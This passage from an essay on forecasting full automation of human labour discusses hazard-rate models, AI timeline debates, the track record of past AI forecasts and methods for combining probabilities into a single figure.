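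The argument from physical brains also has a gap, because feasibility also requires the machine to be cheaper than a person. Carlsmith notes that a brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows thinking that uses little energy, but engineers may not be able to match that soon. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the computers of 2023 were about 100,000 times less efficient than brains in cost and energy, and expected at most a hundredfold improvement within fifteen years. Their estimate of the brain's computing power is very uncertain, and better algorithms might need far less computing power, but in any case the existence of brains is no evidence of when machines will become cheaper than people.

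Chalmers's conclusion also falls well short of labour replacement, which further depends on adoption and demand. Most of the remaining uncertainty is in the condition "absent defeaters", and a longer horizon also gives defeaters more time to occur.

### Competing hazard rates

Suppose that full replacement has a constant hazard rate of 2% a year, and that something which would prevent it permanently, such as a lasting ban or the collapse of civilisation, has a hazard rate of 0.5%. Whichever happens first decides the matter. In any year replacement is four times as likely as a block, so the eventual probability of replacement is

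2 / (2 + 0.5) = 80%

With r for the yearly hazard of replacement and b for that of a permanent block, the probability of replacement within T years is

r / (r + b) × (1 − e^(−(r + b)T))

Over a century, this gives a 73% probability of full replacement, an 18% probability of a block, and an 8% probability that neither has happened by then.

| Yearly hazard of replacement | Yearly hazard of a permanent block | Replacement within a century | Replacement eventually |
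|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 86% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 84% | 95% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 73% | 80% |
| 2% | 2% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.2% | 0.05% | 18% | 80% |

The eventual probability depends only on the ratio of the two hazards. Both hazards in the last row are a tenth of those in the third, which makes replacement within a century unlikely, but the eventual probability is still 80%. Slow progress is therefore no reason to lower the eventual probability unless it also makes a permanent block more likely to come first.

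The probability of full replacement can stay below 100% over unlimited time, even if nothing blocks it. If the hazard of replacement starts at 2% a year and shrinks by 2% of its value each year, perhaps because the remaining jobs are increasingly hard to automate, the total hazard over all future time adds up to 1. The eventual probability is then 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The hazard also falls in Davidson's base-rate model, but slowly enough that the total grows without limit, so the probability approaches 100%.

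A forecaster who also thinks there is a 10% chance that full replacement is impossible has to multiply her eventual probability by 0.9. With the hazards of 2% and 0.5%, this lowers it from 80% to 72%.

### What could make a block permanent

The calculation depends heavily on the word "permanent". A ban that governments have a 1% chance of repealing each year would last a century on average, but its chance of still being in force after 500 years is less than 1%. Replacement could go ahead once the ban was repealed. Such a ban greatly lowers the probability of full replacement by 2100 but hardly affects the probability that it ever happens.

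Extinction would most clearly block replacement for good, because replacement as defined here requires that there are still people who could have done the work. The effect of a collapse of civilisation is less certain, because survivors would have many thousands of years to rebuild industry. A collapse would block replacement permanently only if something prevented recovery, perhaps because earlier generations had used up the easily reached coal, oil and ores.

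People sometimes refrain from using a technology. Carlsmith mentions the retreat from nuclear power in countries such as the United States after accidents, the smaller than expected spread of nuclear weapons, and the rejection of human cloning and some kinds of genetic engineering. These cases make a ban on some uses of AI believable, but they are weak evidence that it would be permanent, because none has lasted even a century. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and nobody is known to have cloned a person in the thirty years since. Laplace's rule of succession, with each year as a trial, gives only a 24% chance that this restraint will last another hundred years. Cloning people also never promised much profit, while a firm or country that broke a ban on automation could become much richer than its rivals.

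A ban would therefore last only if its chance of repeal shrank over time. A world government, or a few states that trusted one another's inspections, might achieve this if they could detect every large computing centre. Advanced AI could make such a regime more durable. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that automating the functions of a state would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. The same automation would help a government enforce a ban on replacing workers, if it wanted one. Such a ban would probably come after machines could do most work, so it would lower only the adoption factor.

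### Two forecasts from November 2026

Two current forecasts show how chains of this kind lead informed people to different dates. Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which Patel published on 27 November. In 2025 Patel had asked Erdil why fully automating remote work would take another thirty years, so Erdil's date seems to have moved considerably closer.

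Two weeks before the debate, the AI Futures Project had published its own *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. At that point, an AI company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows progress by much. Without that assumption, it would have to allow for the chance of a pause, which Lifland and colleagues themselves call for.

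Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it historically did, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They take this to mean that AI alone has multiplied the pace by 1.7. They then use several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
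| Extend the recent growth of AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but several of them draw on evidence from one company over a short period, so if that evidence is misleading, those methods will all be wrong. The first method also keeps only the runs that match the new figure, which means relying on the part of the model that its makers had thought least likely. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. A result that surprising suggests that the model itself needs fixing, and Lifland and colleagues had not settled what was wrong with it.

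The group has changed its inputs before. Its "automated coder" milestone is the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This was partly because METR's time horizons had grown faster, and partly because Kokotajlo, impressed by a new model, had cut the horizon he thought the milestone required from three years to one. By August the group preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explained that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

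Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about the next step, when AI does the research. Erdil says they differ mainly in how much they believe in a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI systems improve AI using a fixed stock of computing power, and each improvement makes the next one faster, until perhaps ten years of progress fit into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence supports a 10% to 20% chance of this in the next three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

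The evidence on this step is mixed. A central quantity is the return to research effort, r, which measures whether better AI adds to the research workforce faster than new ideas become harder to find. In a simple model where AI does all the research, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At an r of 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer and progress slows. At 1.2, each takes 11% less time, and at 1.9, 28% less. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three subfields of AI research, and calculate that the pace of progress would grow tenfold within about eighteen months if nothing else slowed it.

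A shortage of computing power might prevent a software-only singularity. Researchers have to test their ideas, and if tests must grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause one. Nobody knows whether tests must grow that way. Training runs can also take three months or more, and the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even today's progress beyond 2028. Given this evidence, 15% and 50% are both defensible probabilities for a software-only singularity, but a figure near 0% or 100% is not.

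A forecast for full automation depends partly on the probability given to an intelligence explosion. Erdil gives a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 and a median date of 2040 for full automation. If an explosion would make full automation 95% likely by 2040, those figures imply a 39% chance by 2040 without one, because 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 39% comes to 50%. Someone who put the explosion at 50% and agreed with Erdil about everything else would give 67% for 2040. The effect is proportionally larger for earlier dates. If full automation by 2030 has a 50% chance after an explosion and a 2% chance without one, Erdil would give 12% and the other forecaster 26%.

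They may also disagree about what follows the research. The AI Futures Project's milestone covers only white-collar work, so it could be reached years before full automation. In Epoch AI's earlier *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil and a colleague discussed whether superhuman researchers or the broad automation of everyday mental and physical tasks would do more to transform the economy. A forecaster who expects the second has less reason to think that a breakthrough inside an AI company would soon lead to the automation of construction work.

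The choice between 2028 and 2040 makes a modest difference to the probability of replacement by 2100. At a 0.5% yearly risk of a permanent block, the extra twelve years add about six percentage points to the chance that the block comes first. The disagreement over the next few years should be easier to resolve. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any video game on the online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence by then. If robots can fold laundry that well but AI companies still depend on human researchers, the result will support Erdil's forecast.

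## How past forecasts have fared

Many forecasts older than Erdil's and Kokotajlo's have already reached their dates, and some of them missed badly, in both directions.

### Forecasts that came too early

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The forecast was about what machines would be able to do, and it had not come true by 1985. Simon did not expect this ability to cause mass unemployment, because he thought comparative advantage would keep people in work.

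Simon gave no probability, so nobody can measure how bad his forecast was. Its Brier score would be 1, the worst possible, if he was certain, and 0.36 if he privately thought the outcome 60% likely. One famous miss is also weak evidence about how accurate other experts are.

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the date by which the predictor gave a 50% chance, if there was one, and the midpoint if the predictor gave a range.

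Predictions of when human-level AI would arrive often differed by fifty years, so most of them must be far from the truth. About a third put it 16 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. The predictions gave little support to a popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions that could be used to test it, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

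The paper's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, rests on a mistake. The paper reported that 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts chose the 16-to-25-year range. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than on a model or an argument. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the data by occupation.

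| Who made the prediction | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look different, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The table can't show which group is more accurate. People who work on AGI may know more about it, or they may have chosen the work because they were already optimistic.

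Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and they looked much like the rest. This is weaker evidence against the predictions than it seems, because by 2012 a date for human-level AI could only have failed by being too early. A prediction made in 1970 that AI was sixty years away had not yet been proved wrong, and a date that is too late can't be proved wrong until human-level AI arrives. Published predictions also lean early, according to AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, because optimists are more likely to become experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. When the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most of them seem to have thought that human-level AI would take more than forty years. They were right, but their forecast is much less well remembered than Simon's.

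### Forecasts that came too late

Only narrower achievements that have already happened can show that a forecast was too late, and the clearest cases are in mathematics. In late 2023, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems fit for top journals within 22 years, and of solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem within 27. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased Claude model had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems. The attempt did raise the proven minimum share of the relevant zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. An AI-assisted proof of the whole hypothesis followed in November, 24 years before the date by which the survey gave a 50% chance.

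The exact wording of the tasks complicates the comparison. One task in the survey required a machine to pick a problem from a list and solve it "without more input from humans", so an AI-assisted proof counts only if people did not steer it. The theorem question required AI to prove such results routinely and to come up with the theorems as well. This result does not meet the last requirement, because Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859.

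The table compares the survey's forecasts for these and some other tasks with what machines could do in December 2026. The verdicts are judgements, because no one has run the survey's tasks as formal tests.

| Task | 50% date in the 2023 survey | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a language model so that it does better on a benchmark | by 2028 | Very probably met |
| Find and patch a security flaw in widely used software | by 2033 | Probably met |
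| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | by 2033 | Not yet met |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 2040 | Not met |
| Research and write a paper fit for a leading machine-learning conference | 2042 | Unclear |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2045 | Proofs yes, finding the theorems unclear |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2050 | Met, if the human help was small enough |

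Part of the evidence on fine-tuning comes from RE-Bench, a test of open-ended machine-learning problems. AI had overtaken the human baseline on it by the end of 2025. On security, AI could by then solve 82% of a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, but finding a flaw in a competition differs from patching one in a real project. The laundry milestone is unmet if Erdil is right to treat folding at roughly human speed as a forecast for 2027. The research-paper milestone is the hardest to judge. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the two- to four-hour research tasks they receive, but a conference paper takes months.

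### What resolved tasks say about calibration

An error of 24 years does not prove that the researchers were badly calibrated, because a 50% date in 2050 leaves room for an early arrival. If the hazard rate were constant, a 50% chance within 27 years would imply a 7% chance within three. Events that unlikely do happen, and the survey asked about 39 tasks, so choosing the most surprising one afterwards makes any group of forecasters look worse than it is. The two mathematical tasks also depend on much the same abilities, so they are closer to one surprise than to two.

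Checking calibration properly takes many questions. If forecasters give a 10% chance to each of 36 unrelated events, about 3.6 should happen, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Even seven, roughly double the expected number, would be only borderline evidence of miscalibration. Tasks that all depend on progress in language models are closely related, so the check would need even more of them.

The 2016 survey offers a fairer test because a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities has scored a whole set of its tasks. Of the 32 tasks scored in February 2023, the researcher judged that ten had become feasible in time, compared with about nine implied by the survey's median answers. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. The score would have been worse if every date had been 1.5 times further away (0.26) or 1.5 times closer (0.29), so on average the respondents had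 the pace about right.

The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks would come when. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 would happen, and gave each a 31% chance, would have scored 0.215, almost the same as the researchers. Their forecasts did reflect some sense of the order, since shuffling them among the tasks gave a worse score of 0.31. But the scoring method rounded their probabilities down, which worsened their score somewhat, and their errors on particular tasks cancelled most of the remaining advantage. They overestimated the speed of progress in games and robotics and underestimated it in writing and coding.

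The result also depends on who judges the tasks. Rethink Priorities changed its verdicts on two tasks after readers objected, which moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. It put the true number of tasks met at anywhere from 7 to 15. One of those readers then looked at the 2022 survey and thought it "total garbage". Its respondents had estimated that AI was about five years away from several milestones that ChatGPT reached within months, and from at least one that AI had already reached. If the 2016 group did well and the 2022 group did badly, the earlier success may have been luck.

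### The drift test

Readers can find a fault in a forecast before the outcome is known. If a forecaster expects that next year she will assign a higher probability to the same event by the same deadline, she should raise her probability now. Her probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

Dora, an invented forecaster, gives a 40% probability to full automation being feasible by 2060. She thinks there is a 70% chance that next year's AI models will impress her, which would raise her probability to 50%. If they disappoint her, she must be prepared to drop to about 17%, because 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 17% ≈ 40%. She can expect to revise upwards more often than downwards, as long as the rarer falls are larger, but she can't expect to end up higher on average. If disappointing models would leave her at 40%, her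 probability today should be 47%.

The rule applies to probabilities, but people often misapply it to dates. Suppose a forecaster thinks full automation has a constant hazard rate and a 50% chance of arriving within twenty years. If ten years pass without it and she learns nothing else, her 50% date will still be twenty years away. It will have moved back a decade without her having made a mistake. Her probability for the original deadline will have fallen from 50% to 29%, but this fall is exactly balanced by the 29% chance that automation would have arrived in those ten years and raised the probability to 100%. The old joke that AI is always twenty years away therefore describes a coherent, if unhelpful, forecast.

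If the only news were that the machines hadn't arrived, forecast dates should move later. The survey date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has instead moved earlier in every round since 2016, by 19 years in all, so researchers must have been responding to evidence of progress. The pattern is only weak evidence that they responded too slowly, since three moves in the same direction would happen a quarter of the time even if each were equally likely to go either way. The other questions do not show the same steady movement. The date for full automation of labour (FAOL) moved 28 years later before it moved earlier, and Grace and colleagues found that the later surveys put 15 of the 18 tasks they could compare with 2016 further off.

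Forecasters elsewhere have also moved their dates closer. Between 2023 and 2025, the median date for AGI on Metaculus moved from 2039 to 2031. Everyone was watching the same language models improve, so this is not independent confirmation. The drift rule also strictly applies to one person's beliefs, so a panel that surveys the same people repeatedly, such as LEAP, could test it much better than the AI Impacts surveys. The test would check whether people who revise their forecasts in one round tend to revise them in the same direction in the next.

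The rule is still useful to readers of these surveys. A reader who feels sure that the next survey will bring the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) forward again, from 2042 to the late 2030s, already believes the earlier date and should use it.

### Forecasts for 2025

Questions that close within a year or so give a clearer record of forecasters' accuracy. In a survey run around the start of 2025 by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, 421 people forecast how AI would develop by the end of that year. Most were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

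| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
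| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with Cybench the main exception. They were a little easier to make than they look, because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 72% before many people answered.

Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were much worse. Revenue was nearly twice the median forecast, partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the true end-of-2024 figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion. Respondents also expected public concern about technology to grow about fivefold, but it grew by about 50%.

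The forecasters also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to support a strong conclusion, but the error on weapons clearly arose because respondents had doubted that AI could give useful help to people with only basic training.

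For labour replacement, the error in forecasting revenue matters more than the success in forecasting benchmarks, because it concerns adoption. These unusually enthusiastic forecasters could not predict customers' spending on AI even a year ahead.

### The Persuasion Tournament

In the summer and autumn of 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, which the institute summarises in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the average probability each group had given to the results AI achieved.

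| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But they all reflect the same advance in language models. Treating them as a single surprise, with average probabilities of 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters, gives a factor of only 2.5. The factor by which to shift trust towards the experts lies between these two figures, probably nearer 2.5.

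The same forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

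Neither group's typical member, though, did better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but still no better than extending the trend. This is partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, the result gives some reason to doubt a panel's judgement and to favour trend-based methods for forecasts a few years ahead.

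### From a few years to a century

Records of forecasts made more than ten years ahead are scarce. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many old forecasts are too vague to score or concern things that no one kept measuring. Some did well, such as a 1980 forecast that put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, when the actual figure was a little over 6.1 billion. But population changes slowly, and many of the people who would be alive in 2000 had already been born.

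The best long-range test of expert judgement also concerns things that change slowly. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy fell faster as the time horizon lengthened on subjects where expertise had given no advantage even in the short run.

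This is mildly encouraging, since it shows that knowledge can still help forecasters 25 years ahead. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects on which change is rare, to give forecasters a fair chance. If a border has a 5% chance of moving in 25 years, someone who always answers 5% will score extremely well without knowing anything about particular countries. Full automation would be unprecedented, and 2100 is three times as far away as the longest of these forecasts looked.

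The evidence so far doesn't show that people who are good at short-range forecasts are better at long-range ones. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for 2025 as people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but by no more than chance could explain. In the Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with views about the risks to humanity by 2100.

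Forecasters can agree about how AI will progress over the next year and still disagree about what that progress means. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, who differ less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about how much those scores have to do with replacing workers. A correct forecast of scores on the FrontierMath benchmark therefore supports both of them equally.

Views that imply different forecasts may still take decades to tell apart. A 2% yearly chance of full automation implies a 78% chance that it happens in the 74 years to 2100, while a 0.5% yearly chance implies 31%. But the chance of no full automation in the next three years is 94% on the first view and 98.5% on the second, so three years without it would shift the odds between them by only 5%.

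Errors in a growth rate also start small and compound. If the AI Digest's forecasters had started from the right revenue figure and tripled it, their forecast would have been too low by a factor of 1.6. The same error every year for five years would make it too low by a factor of ten. Over longer periods the trend itself may end, and then skill at extending it doesn't help.

The next group of Persuasion Tournament questions closes in 2030. One is about labour force participation in rich countries, and another is about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The answers will come eight years after the 2022 forecasts, about a tenth of the way to 2100.

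## Combining the methods into a figure or a range

No method has a good enough record to rely on alone for a forecast a century ahead. A forecaster who wants a figure has to combine several, and she can use each to estimate one of the three factors: feasibility, adoption and the end of demand for human work.

The example below estimates the probability that, by 2126, paid human hours per adult will be under 1% of today's, or about 12 minutes a week. As before, a fall caused by a slump or extinction does not count. All the inputs are illustrative.

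| Factor | Low | Central | High | Result if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible by 2126 | 60% | 85% | 97% | 20% to 33% |
| Allowed and adopted by 2126, given feasible | 70% | 85% | 95% | 24% to 32% |
| No lasting demand for human work by 2126, given both | 10% | 40% | 80% | 7% to 58% |
| Product of all three | 4% | 29% | 74% | |

The central values multiply to 29%. The last column is more informative than the outer results of 4% and 74%, which each require all three factors to sit at the same end of their ranges. Most surveys and public arguments are about feasibility, but a forecaster who became certain of it would raise the result only from 29% to 34%. Moving the demand factor across its range changes the result eightfold.

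How much each input matters depends on how wide its range is. If the low value for feasibility were 10% instead of 60%, feasibility would matter as much as demand, so the ranges need defending as much as the central values do.

### What supports each input

Davidson's base-rate model, starting in 1956 with a 10% probability that full automation will never be feasible, gives a 19% probability that it will be feasible by 2126. To reach even the low value of 60%, a forecaster has to judge that the evidence the model leaves out, taken together, is 6.5 times as likely if full automation becomes feasible by then as if it does not. The central value requires a factor of about 25, and the high value about 140.

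The surveys of AI researchers point to the upper part of that range, but not consistently. The 2023 answers about tasks reach 80% by 2110, while the answers about occupations in the latest round reach 50% only in 2098. Someone who trusts the occupation answers could reasonably choose a figure near 60%. The central 85% suits someone who trusts the task answers and adds a little for the later deadline and AI's recent results in mathematics. A figure of 97% leaves only three points for the chance that research collapses, that physical work stays too expensive to automate, or that machines can never do some large part of human work.

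Societies have often delayed adopting new technologies but have rarely refused them permanently. If full automation becomes feasible in 2050, society has 76 years to adopt it by 2126. A 0.1% yearly chance of a permanent block would leave a 93% chance of avoiding one over that period, and a 0.5% yearly chance would leave 68%, which is roughly the range in the table. But feasibility might come late. Suppose 10 of the 85 percentage points assigned to feasibility fall after 2110, and adoption by 2126 has only a 10% chance in those futures. Adoption would then need a 95% chance in the other futures where automation becomes feasible to average 85%, so that central value is somewhat high.

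The demand factor has the least evidence behind it. None of the surveys and panels described so far asked about it directly. Karger's economists came closest, but their rapid scenario stops short of machines that can do everything. The survival of professional chess favours a low value, and so does the threshold, since twelve minutes of paid human work a week would keep hours from falling below it. Restrepo's doubt that a preference for humans would outlast a large gap in quality favours a higher value, as does the possibility that people who no longer need wages would do such work for nothing. The 40% is close to a guess, and it applies only to this threshold. If the threshold were 10% of today's hours, and that raised the factor to 60%, the central result would be 43%.

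Multiplying uncertain inputs can also misrepresent what the forecaster believes. Bates warns in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages mislead when the inputs to a chain of conditional probabilities could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. The inputs in the table are not that uncertain, but suppose a forecaster thought the demand factor was equally likely to be 0.1% or 80%, depending on a fact about human nature that she couldn't determine. Her average would still be 40% and her result 29%, which would be the right price for a bet. But she should tell her readers that she believes someone who knew the fact would say either 58% or less than 0.1%.

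### Counting each piece of evidence once

Treating each method as fresh evidence can count the same information more than once. Suppose a forecaster starts with the base rate of 19%, then moves to 80% because AI researchers give about that figure. Next she considers the rapid growth in AI's abilities, which she judges four times as likely if full automation is coming by 2126 as if it isn't. She multiplies her odds of 4 to 1 by four and gets 16 to 1, or 94%.

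She has counted the growth twice, because the researchers had watched the same systems improve before they answered. They also knew that seventy years of research had not yet produced full automation. If she trusts their judgement, she should stop at 80%. If she prefers her own, she can start from the base rate, apply the factor of four once, and get 48%. She could also choose a figure between the two, but she has no grounds for going above both unless she knows something the researchers didn't.

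The latest AI Impacts respondents answered in December 2024, so the progress of the past two years is evidence they did not have. A forecaster who starts from their figure should adjust it only for the part of that progress they did not expect. Respondents who put even odds on machines mastering every task by 2042 already expected rapid improvement, so two years of improvement at that pace is little reason to change their figure.

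Large samples reduce error less than their size suggests. If the errors of any two researchers have a correlation of 0.5, because they read the same papers and share the same hopes, then averaging 1,580 of their forecasts is no more accurate than averaging two forecasts with independent errors. At a correlation of 0.1, the average is about as accurate as one from ten independent forecasts. Adding a second panel of people who follow the same news hardly helps.

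A forecaster can also count the same obstacle twice by putting a source under the wrong factor. Some researchers may have answered the question about full automation of labour (FAOL) as if it were about adoption. If she uses their late dates for feasibility and then multiplies by 85% for adoption, she has counted slow adoption twice. The economists' forecasts of labour force participation cause a similar problem. They already combine what machines will do, whether firms will use them and whether people will still want human workers, so they can serve as a check on the final product but not as a value for the third factor.

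Sometimes the probabilities come from separate sources, and nobody knows how the events are connected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), the chance that two events both happen is at most the smaller of their probabilities and at least their sum minus 100%. If the 85%, 85% and 40% came from three unrelated panels, none of which assumed the other events, applying these limits twice would put the chance of all three events between 10% and 40%. Multiplying the figures to get 29% is justified only when each is conditional on the ones before it.

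The order of averaging and multiplying matters too. Suppose one forecaster gives all the low values in the table and another gives all the high ones. Averaging their final answers of 4% and 74% gives 39%, while averaging their inputs first and then multiplying gives 29%. Averaging the final answers is the better way to combine two complete views, because the forecaster who is optimistic about machines is optimistic at every step, and averaging the inputs ignores that pattern.

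### Objections to giving any number

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would probably distrust the 29% however carefully someone combined the inputs. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. They are writing about human extinction, but most of their argument also applies to the full replacement of human labour.

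The first way to justify a probability is inductive, from a reference class of similar cases. Narayanan and Kapoor find no suitable class for extinction by AI, and the candidate classes for labour replacement give figures from almost zero to 67%. The second is deductive, from a trusted model. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because physics relates an asteroid's size to how often one that big arrives. Economic models of automation have no such backing, since their results depend on assumptions such as whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. The third is subjective judgement, which a sceptic might accept from someone with a good forecasting record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at forecasting elections is no evidence of skill at forecasting something so different.

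They also calculate how hard it is to detect errors about rare events. If a forecaster is perfect except that she never gives a probability below 1%, showing from results alone that she is worse than a perfect forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score. This part of the argument doesn't apply to figures like 29%. On questions where the true chance is 40%, about 65 independent ones would be enough to give a forecaster who says 40% a 95% chance of outscoring one who says 20%. But it would be difficult to find even 65 questions that resemble labour replacement and will be settled within anyone's career.

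Narayanan and Kapoor think predictions of economic effects, including changes in the labour market, can be useful, so they could accept forecasts of employment in 2035 while rejecting the 29% for 2126. They also want forecasters to explain the process and evidence behind every forecast. One reader's comment under the essay points out that if the probabilities are too uncertain to support restricting AI, they also seem too uncertain to support the essay's statement that restrictions would probably increase the risk.

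The doubt is much older than AI. In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) listed things for which he saw no scientific basis for calculating a probability, including the obsolescence of a new invention and the position of private wealth-owners in society in 1970, then only 33 years away. "We simply do not know," he wrote. Both examples are close to the question of whether machines will replace human labour.

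The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, called measurable uncertainty "risk" and kept "uncertainty" for the kind nobody can measure. His example was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, a decision so particular that there are too few similar ones to count. But Knight also made two concessions that proponents of numbers can use. The manufacturer does judge how likely he is to be right, and acts on that judgment. And his decision differs from an insurable risk in degree, because nothing is completely unlike everything else. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report a similar reply to the claim that unique events have no probabilities: every event is unique in some way, depending on the choice of reference class.

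### What people lose by refusing

People who decline to give a number usually describe the future with a word instead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean the odds were good (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*). Similarly, two people can agree that full automation is "unlikely" when one means 2% and the other means 40%.

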